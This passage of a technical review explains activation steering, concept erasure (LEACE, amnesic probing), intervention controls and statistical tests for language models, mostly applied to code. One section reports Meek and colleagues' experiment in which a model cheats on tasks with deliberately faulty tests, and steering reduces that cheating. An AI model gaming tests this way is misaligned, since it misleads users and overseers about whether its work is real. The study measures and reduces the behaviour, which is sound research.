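To set feature $j$ to a chosen value $c$, a researcher adds the difference between $c$ and the feature's current strength:

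$$h \leftarrow h + \big(c - a_j(h)\big)\,d_j$$

where $d_j$ is the feature's row in the decoder. Choosing $c = 0$ switches the feature off. The formula changes the original hidden state and does not substitute the decoder's reconstruction, because the reconstruction is imperfect and would bring in errors unrelated to the feature. Even so, the encoder may not read exactly $c$ afterwards, since its weights for a feature differ from that feature's decoder row.

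Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) point out in *Codebook Features* that no feature is ever fully off in an ordinary hidden state, because the state is a continuous vector in which features are only more or less active. They retrained models so that parts of each layer could output only a sum of a few vectors from a fixed list, which makes each vector either present or absent. In a small model trained on sequences from a machine with 100 states, replacing one state's vector with another's made the model continue the sequence almost as if the machine were in the second state. Retraining lowered next-token accuracy from 50.5 to 46.7 percent in a model with 410 million parameters. It also changes the model, so results from the retrained version may not hold for the original.

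### Three things called deactivation

Researchers use "deactivation" for pushing the probe to 0.01, for projecting the direction out, and for resetting the hidden state to an average. The reset replaces the part along the direction with its average over many inputs. If $\mu$ is the average hidden state, then

$$h \leftarrow h - v^\top(h - \mu)\,v$$

The hidden state from the worked example shows how much these operations differ. Its score is 3, and $|w|$ is 2. Suppose the probe's offset $b$ is 1 and the average score over equal numbers of commented and uncommented files is 0.

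| Operation | Shift along the direction | Probability of "commented" afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Push to 0.01 | −3.80 | 0.01 |
| Project out | −1.00 | 0.73 |
| Reset to average | −1.50 | 0.50 |

The push makes the hidden state indicate "no comments here", which shows what the model would write if it treated the file as uncommented. Projection removes everything along the direction, so the probe's output depends only on its offset and is 0.73 for every file here, with or without comments. This tests whether the model requires anything along that direction. The reset makes the hidden state uninformative about whether the file has comments, which tests whether the model benefits from distinguishing commented files from uncommented ones.

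Making the hidden state uninformative about a concept and pushing it to "absent" can give different results. If a model treats code as commented unless something indicates otherwise, for example, removing the information about comments might change nothing, while pushing the state to "absent" might change the output a great deal.

Another weakness of projection is that zero may not be a neutral value. If commented files average 11 along a direction and uncommented ones average 9, projection moves both to 0, far from either group. The reset avoids this by moving both to 10.

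*MidSteer* (2026) also describes switching the concept, which reverses its statistical relation to the hidden states. Subtracting twice what the reset subtracts along the difference of means does this on average, so the hidden states for files with comments come to resemble those for files without them, and vice versa.

### What survives an erasure

Removing one direction often fails to remove the concept. In the earlier two-entry example, the best probe has weights proportional to $(1, -0.8)$ and is right 80 percent of the time. Projecting out that direction still leaves the averages of the two groups 0.62 apart, and a newly trained probe is right 59 percent of the time.

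Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, therefore repeated the step. They studied grammatical properties, such as parts of speech, in BERT, a model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They trained a linear probe, projected its directions out, trained another probe on what was left, and continued until no probe beat always guessing the most common label by more than one percentage point. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words.

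Removing information about where phrases begin took 36 directions. Before the removal, a probe could identify phrase beginnings with 85 percent accuracy, compared with 59 percent for guessing. BERT's word-prediction accuracy stayed at 94 percent after the removal, so that layer contained the information but word prediction did not require it. Removing information about grammatical dependencies, such as which word is the subject of a verb, took 738 of the 768 dimensions. Word-prediction accuracy fell to 7 percent, but removing 738 random directions also lowered it to 12 percent, so little of the drop can be attributed to the loss of grammatical information.

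*LEACE* (2023) showed that so many removals are unnecessary. It proves that a linear probe can do no better than a constant guess exactly when all groups have the same average hidden state, with performance measured by any convex loss, the kind that probes normally minimise in training. For a yes-or-no concept, one direction is therefore enough. If $v$ is the difference of means, left at its natural length, and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the hidden states, the smallest edit that equalises the averages is

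$$h \leftarrow h - \frac{w^\top(h-\mu)}{w^\top v}\,v, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1}v$$

The formula measures the concept with the weights that detect it best, then subtracts it along the direction in which it changes the hidden state. In the two-entry example, the formula keeps the second entry unchanged and replaces the first with the value predicted from file length alone.

The result can depend on the method. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the BERT experiment with three ways of removing grammatical dependencies. Mean projection, the second method here, removes one difference of means for each label.

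| Method | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated projection | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Mean projection | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| LEACE | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% |

The unaltered model scored 94.1 percent. Removing information about grammatical dependencies lowered that score by 7 to 85 percentage points, depending on the method. The largest drop can't be used to measure the model's reliance on this information, because random removal lowered the score even more.

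A concept can survive even LEACE because groups with equal averages can still have different distributions, and the later layers of a language model are not linear. For example, if hidden states for commented files lie equally often at −2 and 2 along some direction, and those for uncommented files lie at 0, the averages match, but a single MLP layer could easily tell the groups apart. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that even a linear score can remain informative, as measured by AUROC, when the averages are equal. If commented files score −1 three times out of four and 3 otherwise, and uncommented files always score 0, both groups average 0, but the uncommented file has the higher score in 75 percent of pairs of one commented and one uncommented file.

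The model can also rebuild a concept after it is erased. If the erasure is at layer 10, attention at layer 11 can fetch the information from tokens that still carry it. *LEACE* therefore includes a procedure that erases a concept at every layer. Erasing part-of-speech information this way from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. An older method that ignores correlations between entries raised the error to 3.24, which would have made parts of speech look far more important than they are.

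### Which layers

Researchers often intervene at the layer where a probe reads the concept best. Meek and colleagues built a direction at every fourth layer of the 64-layer model Qwen3.5-27B and steered at layer 35, where the direction best separated reasoning that leads to cheating from reasoning that declines to cheat. This is convenient, but the layer where a concept is easiest to detect may not be the one where intervening has the most effect. In BERT, *LEACE* found that erasing part-of-speech information did the most damage at layer 11, although probes read it best at earlier layers. Earlier work using repeated projection had found the most damage at layer 6. It is safer to test the intervention itself at several layers, using examples kept apart from the final test.

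Shifts made at several layers add up. A shift at layer 20 stays in the residual stream, so the probe at layer 21 is applied to a hidden state that already contains it. Suppose the shift of −3.80 has brought the score to −4.60, and the next layer has the same probe. No further shift is needed if that layer adds nothing along the direction, but if its update raises the score by 2, the formula gives a further shift of −1. A researcher who added −3.80 at each of 32 layers could end up with a total shift of −122.

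Imani and colleagues avoid this pile-up by computing each layer's shift from the hidden state that the earlier changes produced. But their probes were trained on unaltered runs, so they may misread altered hidden states. *LEACE* addresses this by fitting its erasers in sequence. It fits and applies the first eraser, runs the altered hidden states through the next layer, and fits the second eraser to the result.

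The strength of an intervention depends partly on how many layers it changes. Imani and colleagues change every layer where a probe's test accuracy is above 0.84, which is the lowest median accuracy among their concepts and models. About half the layers or more therefore qualify for every concept, and concepts that are easier for probes to detect have more layers changed. If Javadocs show a stronger effect than single-line comments, this could be partly because more layers were changed.

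Changing too few layers weakens the effect. In the experiment with the 100-state machine, Tamkin and colleagues got a nearly complete switch by replacing the vectors in all the MLP layers, but a much smaller one by replacing them in a single layer.

### Which tokens and how hard

Changing the activations only at the last token of a file leaves those at the comment tokens unchanged, so the model can still attend to the comments whenever it generates a new token. Meek and colleagues steer at every token of the model's reasoning. This is harder for the model to bypass, but it also changes activations at tokens where the concept is irrelevant.

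Adding a concept's direction at an earlier position can affect the model's answer more than adding it at the final position. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) gave a model the text "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is" and estimated the effect of adding a direction for "green" at each position. The estimated effect on the probability of answering "green" was 3.2 times as large at the word "green", seven positions before the end, as at the final position.

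Researchers usually choose the steering strength by search. Tahimic and Cheng tried strengths at intervals of 10 on problems set aside for this purpose, then narrowed the search around the best value. For the feature meant to improve code, they maximised the share of failing solutions that steering repaired, which gave a strength of 29. For the feature meant to break code, they maximised the average of the share of working solutions that steering broke and the similarity of the new code to the old. This gave 287, a strength at which even an irrelevant feature did severe damage. Searching for the largest effect will often lead to strengths at which steering in almost any direction has a large effect.

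Reporting the whole range is more informative. In the experiment by Meek and colleagues, the unaltered model cheated in 27 percent of runs on tasks with deliberately faulty tests and solved 75 percent of the original tasks.

| Threshold of the cap | Cheating on faulty tests | Original tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 27% | 75% |
| 0 | 10% | 75% |
| −4 | 5% | 77% |
| −8 | 3% | 77% |
| −12 | 0% | 72% |

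Cheating falls steadily as the cap tightens, as expected if the direction has a real effect. The solve rates are less conclusive because each comes from 60 runs and has a 90 percent confidence interval almost 20 points wide, so a loss of several points could have gone unnoticed.

### Why equal pushes have unequal effects

Shafran and Geva explain why the same push works at one token and fails at another. Let $p$ be the model's probabilities for the next token, and let $r$ mark the tokens that express the concept with 1 and all others with 0, so that $r^\top p$ is the total probability of expressing it. The matrix $J$ describes how the scores that the model turns into probabilities respond to a small change in the hidden state. For a small push $v$, the change in the concept's probability is approximately the covariance of $r$ and $Jv$, weighted by $p$, and a covariance splits into three factors:

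$$\Delta(r^\top p) \;\approx\; \underbrace{\sigma_p(Jv)}_{\text{capacity}} \;\cdot\; \underbrace{\sigma_p(r)}_{\text{responsiveness}} \;\cdot\; \underbrace{\mathrm{Corr}_p(r,\, Jv)}_{\text{alignment}}$$

Capacity measures how much the push changes the output at all. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the output was sensitive to only about 23 to 47 directions at a time, roughly 1 percent of the dimensions, and these directions varied with the context. Differences of means had 26 percent more capacity than probe weights, which fits with them being the better default for steering.

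Responsiveness depends only on how likely the concept already is. If its tokens have a total probability of $q$, responsiveness equals $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. This is 0.5 when $q$ is one half, 0.1 when $q$ is 1 percent, and 0.01 when $q$ is 1 in 10,000. So a push that easily changes the outcome of an even choice has almost no effect on a token with very low probability. In the experiments, as long as the text stayed fluent, about 94.5 percent of the added probability went to tokens that were already among the most likely 2.5 percent.

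Syntax determines many of the tokens in code. Wendlinger and colleagues mention braces and semicolons as a reason why steering code may be difficult. When a closing brace is nearly certain, every alternative has a tiny probability, and moderate steering will not change the token. The effect has to come from the few places where several tokens are plausible, such as the name of the function to call.

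Alignment measures whether the push favours the concept's tokens or other tokens. The best direction for a given concept varied greatly between contexts, and a direction computed in one context kept at most 40 percent of its alignment in another. Alignment also explains the example with the boxes. The final position had more than three times the capacity of earlier positions, but its alignment was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the word "green".

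To test the factors together, Shafran and Geva steered towards 50 concepts in 16,000 passages of web text and compared cases in which each factor was high or low. Low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84 percent, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95 percent. Low alignment could reverse the effect, so that steering towards a concept made the concept less likely. They also trained probes restricted to directions with high capacity. With these probes, steering improved by a median of 17 to 118 percent, depending on the model, while median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8 to 90.4 percent.

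The analysis holds strictly only for small pushes, and it measures a concept by the tokens that express it. This limits its use for code, because "correct" and "secure" have no fixed set of tokens. The same function call can be safe in one program and dangerous in another. Its warning about null results still applies, though. An intervention may change nothing because the model doesn't use the concept, or because the experimenter pushed at tokens where no push could have worked.

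### Hidden states that no input produces

An intervention can create a hidden state that no text would produce, and we may learn little from the model's response to it about how the model normally works. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) compares natural and altered hidden states for three common methods, including shifts along a difference of means and reconstructions by a sparse autoencoder. The comparison uses the earth mover's distance, which measures how far one set of points would have to move to match another. For all three methods, the altered hidden states were further from the natural ones than the natural ones were from each other.

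They also built a small network in which this leads to a false conclusion. Its hidden states have four entries. The states are $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1,0)$ for class A, and $(0,0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$ for class B. One unit in the next layer computes $h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4$ and outputs the result only if it is positive. The result is zero or less for all four natural hidden states, so the unit is inactive.

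The mean for A minus the mean for B is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$. Adding this difference to $(0,0,1,0)$ gives $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$, and the silent unit now outputs 0.5. The network classifies the result as A, but only because of that unit, which plays no part in recognising real members of A. When Grant and colleagues moved the altered hidden state back among the natural ones for class A, the classification no longer flipped.

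A departure from natural hidden states can be harmless, for example when the later layers don't use the part that changed. It can also go unnoticed because it alters the output only in contexts that the experiment didn't test. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how far altered hidden states depart from natural ones and testing the intervention in varied contexts.

When natural hidden states all point nearly the same way, cosine similarity can miss an intervention's departure from them. The shift can be small compared with the whole vector but large compared with the usual variation in the direction of the shift. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compared hidden states in Gemma 3 before and after its interventions. The cosine similarity stayed above 0.99, and the lengths changed by no more than about 10 percent, which the paper described as within natural variation.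 But natural hidden states at the same positions almost all had cosine similarities of at least 0.997 with each other.

Meek and colleagues use the Mahalanobis length, which takes that variation into account. For a shift $\delta$ it is

$$\|\delta\|_\Sigma = \sqrt{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta}$$

with $\Sigma$ the covariance of unaltered hidden states. In the two-entry example, a shift of length 1 along the difference of means has a Mahalanobis length of 1.67, and one of the same length along the probe's weights has 2.22. The second is a third more unusual because it raises one entry while lowering another that normally rises with it.

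The 0.01 target carries this risk too. If the probe typically gives real uncommented files a probability of 0.10, pushing commented files to 0.01 shifts them well beyond the level of real uncommented files. With $|w| = 2$, the excess is 1.20, almost a third of the total shift of 3.80. Using the typical probability of real uncommented files as the target would avoid this excess.

Some recent methods try to keep altered hidden states close to those that occur naturally. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studied hidden states that track a quantity between 300 and 700 and found that they lie along a curve. Moving the states along a straight line took the model's predictions far from any that fit the task, while following the curve kept them closer to the target. Comments are either present or absent, so there is no obvious series of intermediate points through which to draw such a curve. *Learning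 a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) doesn't need a curve, because it trains a separate model on a large collection of hidden states and uses it to bring steered states back towards natural ones. A researcher who does this has to measure the concept again afterwards, since the correction may have undone part of the intended change.

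## Measuring the change and ruling out other causes

A difference between the average scores with and without an intervention is weak evidence on its own, because chance or any rough disturbance of the hidden states can produce one.

### Fixed and broken programs

Recall the model that translates 50 of 100 programs correctly, and 56 with a concept switched on. Two quite different interventions could produce this result:

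| | Right both times | Broken | Fixed | Wrong both times | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention A | 50 | 0 | 6 | 44 | 0.03 |
| Intervention B | 36 | 14 | 20 | 30 | 0.39 |

The p-values come from the exact McNemar test, which ignores every problem whose result stayed the same. If an intervention were as likely to break a program as to fix one, each changed result would be like the toss of a fair coin. With $b$ broken and $c$ fixed programs, the p-value is

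$$P = \min\{1,\; 2\Pr[\mathrm{Binom}(b+c,\, \tfrac{1}{2}) \le \min(b,c)]\}$$

For A, the chance that six tosses all land on "fixed" is 1 in 64. The formula doubles this to 0.03 because the effect could have gone either way. For B, the chance of 14 or fewer "broken" in 34 tosses is 0.20, which doubles to 0.39. An ordinary test that treated the two runs as separate samples would give about 0.40 for both interventions, because it would use only the totals of 50 and 56. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which uses McNemar's test to compare two language models on Yiddish, notes that pairing makes a test more powerful because it controls for how hard each item is.

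If an intervention fixes five programs and breaks none, the p-value is 0.06, so an experiment needs at least six changed results to reach the usual threshold of 0.05. In Basu and colleagues' experiment on patient descriptions, the best steering vector fixed the model's answer in 19 urgent cases and broke it in 4, which gives a p-value of 0.003.

The test assumes that only the intervention differs between the two runs, so at temperatures above zero the researcher needs several runs per condition. Testing many layers, strengths and kinds of edit also produces false positives. If 40 useless interventions are tested, about two will have p-values below 0.05 by chance. To account for this, *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), which applies the exact test to interventions on the same items, uses Holm's correction across its 40 paired comparisons.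 The correction requires stronger evidence from each test as the number of tests grows.

Relative changes can also make an effect look larger than it is. If an intervention takes a model from 4 correct programs in 200 to 6, the relative improvement is 50 percent, but the absolute improvement is only one percentage point. Reporting both, along with the counts of fixed and broken programs, prevents this misunderstanding.

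### Whether the output is still code

A program can fail its tests because the logic is wrong, a bracket is missing, or the model has added an explanation that the computer can't run. A researcher should therefore report separately how many outputs parse (are grammatically valid programs) and how many keep the expected format.

Suppose that all 100 of a model's programs parse and 60 pass their tests, and that an intervention lowers the number passing to 40. If all 100 still parse, the model is now writing worse logic. If only 70 parse, then 57 percent of those pass, and most of the drop may come from syntax errors. The 57 percent isn't directly comparable with the original 60 percent, though, because the programs that still parse may be answers to the easier problems.

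Counting lines that look like code is a much cruder measure. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) studied how system prompts, the instructions that developers place before a user's input, change the hidden states of 17 models. For each model, they picked the five layers that system prompts changed most and the five they changed least. They then ran the model with a system prompt on ten coding queries, such as a request for a function that checks whether a number is prime, and replaced the hidden states at the chosen layers with those from a run without the system prompt, a method called patching. They scored the output by the share of lines with indentation, brackets or Python keywords. A model passed if patching the most affected layers changed this share by at least 0.01 more than patching the least affected ones, and 16 of the 17 models passed.

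This score doesn't distinguish working programs from broken ones. The line `return max(0, price + discount)`, which charges the customer too much, counts as code, and so might an English sentence with a bracket in it. If the ten answers have 20 lines each, a difference of 0.01 amounts to two lines. The three largest models easily exceeded the margin, with changes above 0.42 for the most affected layers and below 0.03 for the least affected, so patching clearly altered the form of their output. But the comparison was uneven, because the hidden states at the least affected layers hardly differ with and without a system prompt, so patching those layers disturbed the model far less.

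### The type-prediction experiment

Type prediction has a clearer measure of success, because the programmer's original label serves as the right answer. In 2025, Lucchetti and Guha published an expanded version of their study, using code from 5,382 Python projects and 1.1 million TypeScript files, all of which pass the type checker. As before, they edited each program until the model mispredicted a label it had initially got right.

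In this invented example, the model has to predict the label `int`:

| Edit | First line of the function |
|---|---|
| None | `def final_price(item: Item, discount: int):` |
| Rename a variable | `def final_price(item: Item, tmp: int):` |
| Rename a type | `def final_price(item: Type0, discount: int):` |
| Delete another label | `def final_price(item, discount: int):` |

Another edit gives a built-in type such as `int` a second name.

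Lucchetti and Guha tested two explanations for why such edits mislead a model. The model may never have learned to work out types and may rely on surface cues, such as the habit of using `n` for whole numbers. Or it may be able to work out types from how the program uses each variable, but unfamiliar names prevent this. They took the difference between the mean hidden states of original and edited programs and added it to the last token's hidden state in new edited programs. This vector is the same for every program, so it can't contain the answer to each. If it restores many different labels, the model must be getting them from the program.

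The 2025 version covers five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters: two sizes of StarCoderBase, CodeLlama Instruct, Qwen 2.5 Coder and Llama 3.2 Instruct. The test sets contain 100 tasks that the model gets wrong without steering, and no label is the answer to more than four of them. Without this limit, a vector that simply made `str` more likely could score well.

Steering worked best in the later middle layers, and steering five adjacent layers worked better than steering one or three. It corrected 50 to 60 percent of the tasks, depending on the model, on TypeScript programs altered with all kinds of edits, and up to 80 percent on programs in which only types were renamed.

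Vectors from one language also worked on the other. This is further evidence that they don't just promote particular labels, since a string of text is `str` in Python but `string` in TypeScript. The 2025 version says vectors from the other language were nearly as effective as those from the same language, but the figures for StarCoderBase-1B in the 2024 preprint are more mixed. On Python programs with renamed types, the TypeScript vector corrected 85 percent and the Python vector 90 percent. On programs with all kinds of edit, the vector from the other language did clearly worse. In Python, the TypeScript vector corrected 27 percent and the Python vector 36 percent, while in TypeScript, the Python vector corrected 34 percent and the TypeScript vector 51 percent.

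Lucchetti and Guha also tried putting two examples of edited tasks into the prompt instead of steering, which almost always corrected fewer labels. The comparison somewhat favours steering, because it uses the best steering result for each model and kind of edit, but only two examples in the prompt.

Steering helped the model find labels that fit the program, but it did not make the labels more precise. Many of the labels counted as wrong passed the type checker but were vaguer than the original, such as `any`, which allows every kind of value, or `dict` in place of `Config`. Across 70 combinations of model, language and kind of edit, steering corrected fewer tasks where more of the model's wrong labels already passed the type checker (correlation of −0.69).

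### What a random vector corrects

Almost any disturbance to a model looks helpful when the test set contains only the model's failures, because there are no correct labels to spoil. Suppose a model labels 700 of 1,000 programs correctly, and a random disturbance fixes 15 percent of the wrong labels and spoils 15 percent of the right ones. It fixes 45 and spoils 105, so overall accuracy falls from 70 to 64 percent. On the 300 failures alone, however, accuracy rises from 0 to 15 percent.

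The way Lucchetti and Guha built their test sets probably strengthens this effect. They stopped editing as soon as the model made a mistake, so the right label was probably often a close second, and a small push in any of many directions could restore it.

Their 2024 preprint shows how much a random vector can achieve. These are the results for StarCoderBase-1B in Python:

| Edits | Programs | Steering vector | Random vector |
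|---|---|---|---|
| Rename types | 484 | 90% | 10% |
| Rename types, delete labels | 781 | 60% | 11% |
| Rename types and variables | 1,051 | 56% | 13% |
| Delete labels | 892 | 48% | 20% |
| Rename variables, delete labels | 1,773 | 39% | 18% |
| All edits | 1,572 | 36% | 16% |
| Rename variables | 773 | 24% | 17% |

The direction of the vector clearly matters for renamed types, but its effect is less clear for renamed variables. In Python, the steering vector corrects 24 percent of the programs with renamed variables, and the random vector corrects 17 percent. In TypeScript, the figures are 29 and 26 percent, a difference of about 16 of 539 programs. The gap for renamed variables is wider in the larger StarCoderBase-7B, where the steering vector corrects 20 percent in Python and 26 percent in TypeScript, compared with 11 and 9 percent for the random vector.

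Lucchetti and Guha conclude that the models have a robust mechanism for predicting types and that the edits fail to trigger it. The evidence is strong for renamed types but much weaker for renamed variables, even though renaming variables is the most direct test of whether a model relies on variable names. A paired comparison of the steering vector and the random vector would show whether they correct the same near misses or different sets of programs.

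The 2025 version repeats the random control for all five models in both languages and reports that the steering vectors do significantly better. It shows these results only as curves, so the preprint's table is more exact. It doesn't give the length of the random vector, and a short one would be easy to outperform. Neither version's test sets can show how many correct labels the steering vectors would make incorrect.

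### Choosing the controls

Each control rules out a different explanation:

| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Random direction of equal length | Any push of this size would do the same |
| Direction computed from shuffled labels | The examples and the formula produce the effect, whatever the concept |
| Irrelevant feature, or another concept's direction, at the same layer | Any direction that the model uses would do the same |
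| Reversed sign | The push only damages the output |
| Range of strengths | The effect exists only at one lucky setting |
| Unrelated task | The push changes the model's abilities in general |

A single random direction is not enough as a control, because it can have its own effect. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered the model OLMo towards and away from a category of story events labelled "social". At the second-highest strength, a random direction lowered the rate of these events by 6.6 percentage points. Compared with this random direction, steering one way raised the rate by 23.7 points and steering the other way lowered it by 17.8. Compared with the unaltered model, the rise was 17.1 points and the fall was 24.4, so which effect looks stronger depends on the baseline.

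Using several random vectors shows whether the result depends on which one is chosen. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) used five, each the same length as its steering vector, and its main standardised effect stayed between 4.84 and 5.06 across all five. The study also reversed the answer letters, and the average effect dropped to zero even though the questions were still about the same thing. Testing more random vectors would not have revealed that the effect depended on the letters.

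Random directions can also be too weak a control. Shafran and Geva found that a model's output responds to only about 1 percent of the dimensions at a time, so most of a random vector's length lies in dimensions that have little effect. Directions that the model uses for other purposes are a stricter control. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared a vector for one task with equally long vectors for other tasks. In a Llama model, the task's own vector had an effect of 0.82, and the others had effects between −0.32 and 0.09. In a Qwen model, the task's own vector had an effect of 0.54, but three of the others had effects of 0.61 to 0.67. A random vector had an effect of only 0.18 in Qwen, so the researchers would have wrongly concluded that the effect was specific to the task if they had used only that control.

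The best remedy may be to match controls by how much they disturb the model instead of by length. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) adjusted random vectors until they changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the steering vector did. It also tested vectors of equal length and vectors computed from shuffled labels. The steering vectors, which were differences of means, moved the model's behaviour by an average of 0.124 in the intended direction, while the effects of all three kinds of control stayed near zero.

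Reversing the vector's sign is an easy check, and it is informative if the test set includes both successes and failures. If pushing towards "secure" makes code safer and pushing away makes it less safe, general damage can't explain both results. If the set contains only failures, the reversed vector can't lower a score that is already zero. The strength also matters. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* tested six strengths, and only at the two highest were there statistically supported changes for both signs, in opposite directions from the unaltered model's rate.

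Studies of code don't use these controls consistently. For example, Tahimic and Cheng include an irrelevant feature in their work on correctness, but Imani and colleagues report no random-direction control for comments.

### When later layers compensate

Even if the controls are sound and switching a concept off changes nothing, the model may still have been using the concept, because later layers can make up for what the intervention removed. Researchers call this self-repair.

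McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that later layers can partly compensate for a change to an earlier layer. They tested a model with 7 billion parameters on completing 1,209 factual statements. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on a different prompt and tracked the score of the token the model had originally ranked highest. When they replaced the output of a middle layer, later layers restored about 70 percent of the lost score. Part of the recovery came from another attention layer that increased its contribution. The rest came from MLP layers, which normally lower the leading token's score and now lowered it less.

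Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single attention heads on ordinary text. They compared a head's direct effect, the amount it adds by itself to the right token's score, with how much that score changed when they replaced the head's output. If a head adds 0.5 but the score drops by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up for 0.3. This self-repair appeared in several families of models, but was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it overcompensated, and the model did better without the head.

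Some self-repair happens without a backup mechanism. Before a model turns its last hidden state into token scores, it divides the state by a number proportional to the state's length. Removing a component usually shortens the state, so the model divides by a smaller number, which amplifies what remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this could account for around 30 percent of the self-repair of direct effects.

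Both studies removed whole components, so the 70 percent figure may not hold for a single concept direction. Still, a small effect from deactivating a concept is best read as a lower limit on how much the model normally relies on it. A researcher can test for compensation by holding the later layers at their original outputs and checking whether the effect grows.

Backup mechanisms can also make a positive result harder to interpret. In their 2024 preprint, Lucchetti and Guha raise the possibility that steering just adds noise, which triggers a backup mechanism that finds the right type. They therefore tested a random vector, and its success on 10 to 20 percent of the Python programs suggests that noise does help in some cases.

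### Success through an unusual pathway

An intervention can produce the expected output by a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this happens when a researcher patches only the part of a hidden state that lies along one direction $v$. If $h$ is the current state and $h'$ the one recorded on another input, the patch is

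$$h \leftarrow h + (v^\top h' - v^\top h)\,v$$

Their smallest example is a network that copies its input to its output. For an input $x$, the hidden state is $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second entry plus the third. The first entry does not affect the output. The second would, but it is always zero, so only the third carries the signal.

Suppose we patch from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, along the direction halfway between the first two entries, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The hidden state changes from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The patch leaves the third entry unchanged, even though it seems to have found where the network stores its input. Because the first entry differs between the two runs, patching along this direction also changes the second entry from 0 to 2. Patching either the first or second entry alone would not have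 changed the output.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on sentences where one of two named people gives something to the other and the model must name the recipient. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as intended. The score is the percentage by which a patch reduces the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. A score above 100 means the preference reverses on average.

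| What they patched | In one MLP layer | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 124% |
| The trained direction | 47% | 141% |
| The part of that direction with a route to the output | 14% | 128% |
| The part without one | 0% | 14% |

Patching the whole MLP layer slightly strengthened the preference for the right name, so the layer seems to contribute little to the switch. Patching a single direction inside it nevertheless cut the preference by 47 percent, and most of that effect vanished when the researchers removed the part of the direction that can't reach the output. At least three quarters of the dimensions in this layer can't reach the output, so there are many ways to combine them with dimensions that can and get a misleading effect. In the residual stream, the effect barely changed under the same test. Steering experiments on code usually act on the residual stream,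 where the risk of being misled this way is smaller.

Researchers dispute how to read these results. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that in the small network, which direction counts as genuine and which as misleading depends on the choice of axes. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain more generally why patching one direction can have a larger effect than patching the whole hidden state. They prove that when a hidden state is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up to approximately the effect of patching the whole. If one direction has an effect of 3 and the whole has an effect of 1, the rest must have an effect of about −2. A training method that maximizes the effect will pick out such directions, even if they represent the concept no better.

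In one of Tanyel and Ayvaz's examples, a small Qwen model judged film reviews. Just before the output, a trained direction moved the answer three times as far as copying the entire hidden state did. When they trained the direction to match the effect of the whole hidden state instead of having the largest possible effect, most of the excess disappeared. This held across fourteen models.

Liu (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested the danger directly by planting pathways in language models. These artificial versions of what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways are inactive on every benchmark prompt and activate only under an intervention. On a task about gender, the planted pathways were the main cause of 81 to 100 percent of distributed alignment search's successes when the pathways involved individual units whose activity the researcher could inspect. Liu also developed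 a test that detects such successes based on whether units are active outside their normal range. It distinguished them from genuine successes with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00.

A difference of means is less prone to this problem because it isn't trained to change the output, but choosing the layer and strength with the largest effect reintroduces some of the risk. The type-prediction pairs would allow the check that Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend. A researcher could copy the last token's entire hidden state from the run on the original program into the run on the edited one, at the layers where steering works, and count the corrected labels. If the steering vector corrected more labels than this copy did, the extra corrections would come from something other than what the model normally does with the original program.

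## Separating the concept from the text that carries it

A direction that outperforms every random vector may still represent something other than comments. Stripping the comments from a Java file also shortens it and removes most of its English prose. The resulting direction may track length or prose, and steering along it would then measure the effect of those properties. Even if the direction is right, when a researcher switches the concept off but leaves the comments in the file, their words can still affect the code the model writes.

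### Pairs that differ in more than one way

Length is a known confounder in research on code models. In *Evaluating and Explaining Large Language Models for Code Using Syntactic Structures* (2023), Palacio, Velasco and colleagues studied how a model's overall prediction error relates to how well it predicts particular kinds of code elements. They controlled for the number of tokens and for the size and depth of the syntax tree, which represents how the parts of a program nest.

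Contrast pairs need similar controls. The method `finalPrice` carries the comment `// Price after the discount, never below zero.` A researcher can replace this line with others and record where each version falls along the direction. The expected readings depend on what the direction stands for:

| What replaces the comment | If it stands for comments | If it stands for length | If it stands for English prose |
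|---|---|---|---|
| The original comment | high | high | high |
| Nothing | low | low | low |
| Unused code with as many tokens | low | high | low |
| The same sentence in an unused string | low | high | high |
| `//` and as many meaningless symbols | high | high | low |

The original and the stripped file give the same readings in all three cases, so comparing them doesn't show which explanation is right. Putting the sentence in a string is the most useful single control, because a low reading there rules out both length and prose as explanations.

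A direction for the presence of comments should still give a high reading if the comment falsely says that the price may fall below zero. A drop would suggest that the direction tracks accurate documentation. In a Python version of the code, where the comment starts with `#` instead of `//`, a drop could mean that the direction tracks the two slashes or that the model stores comments differently for each language.

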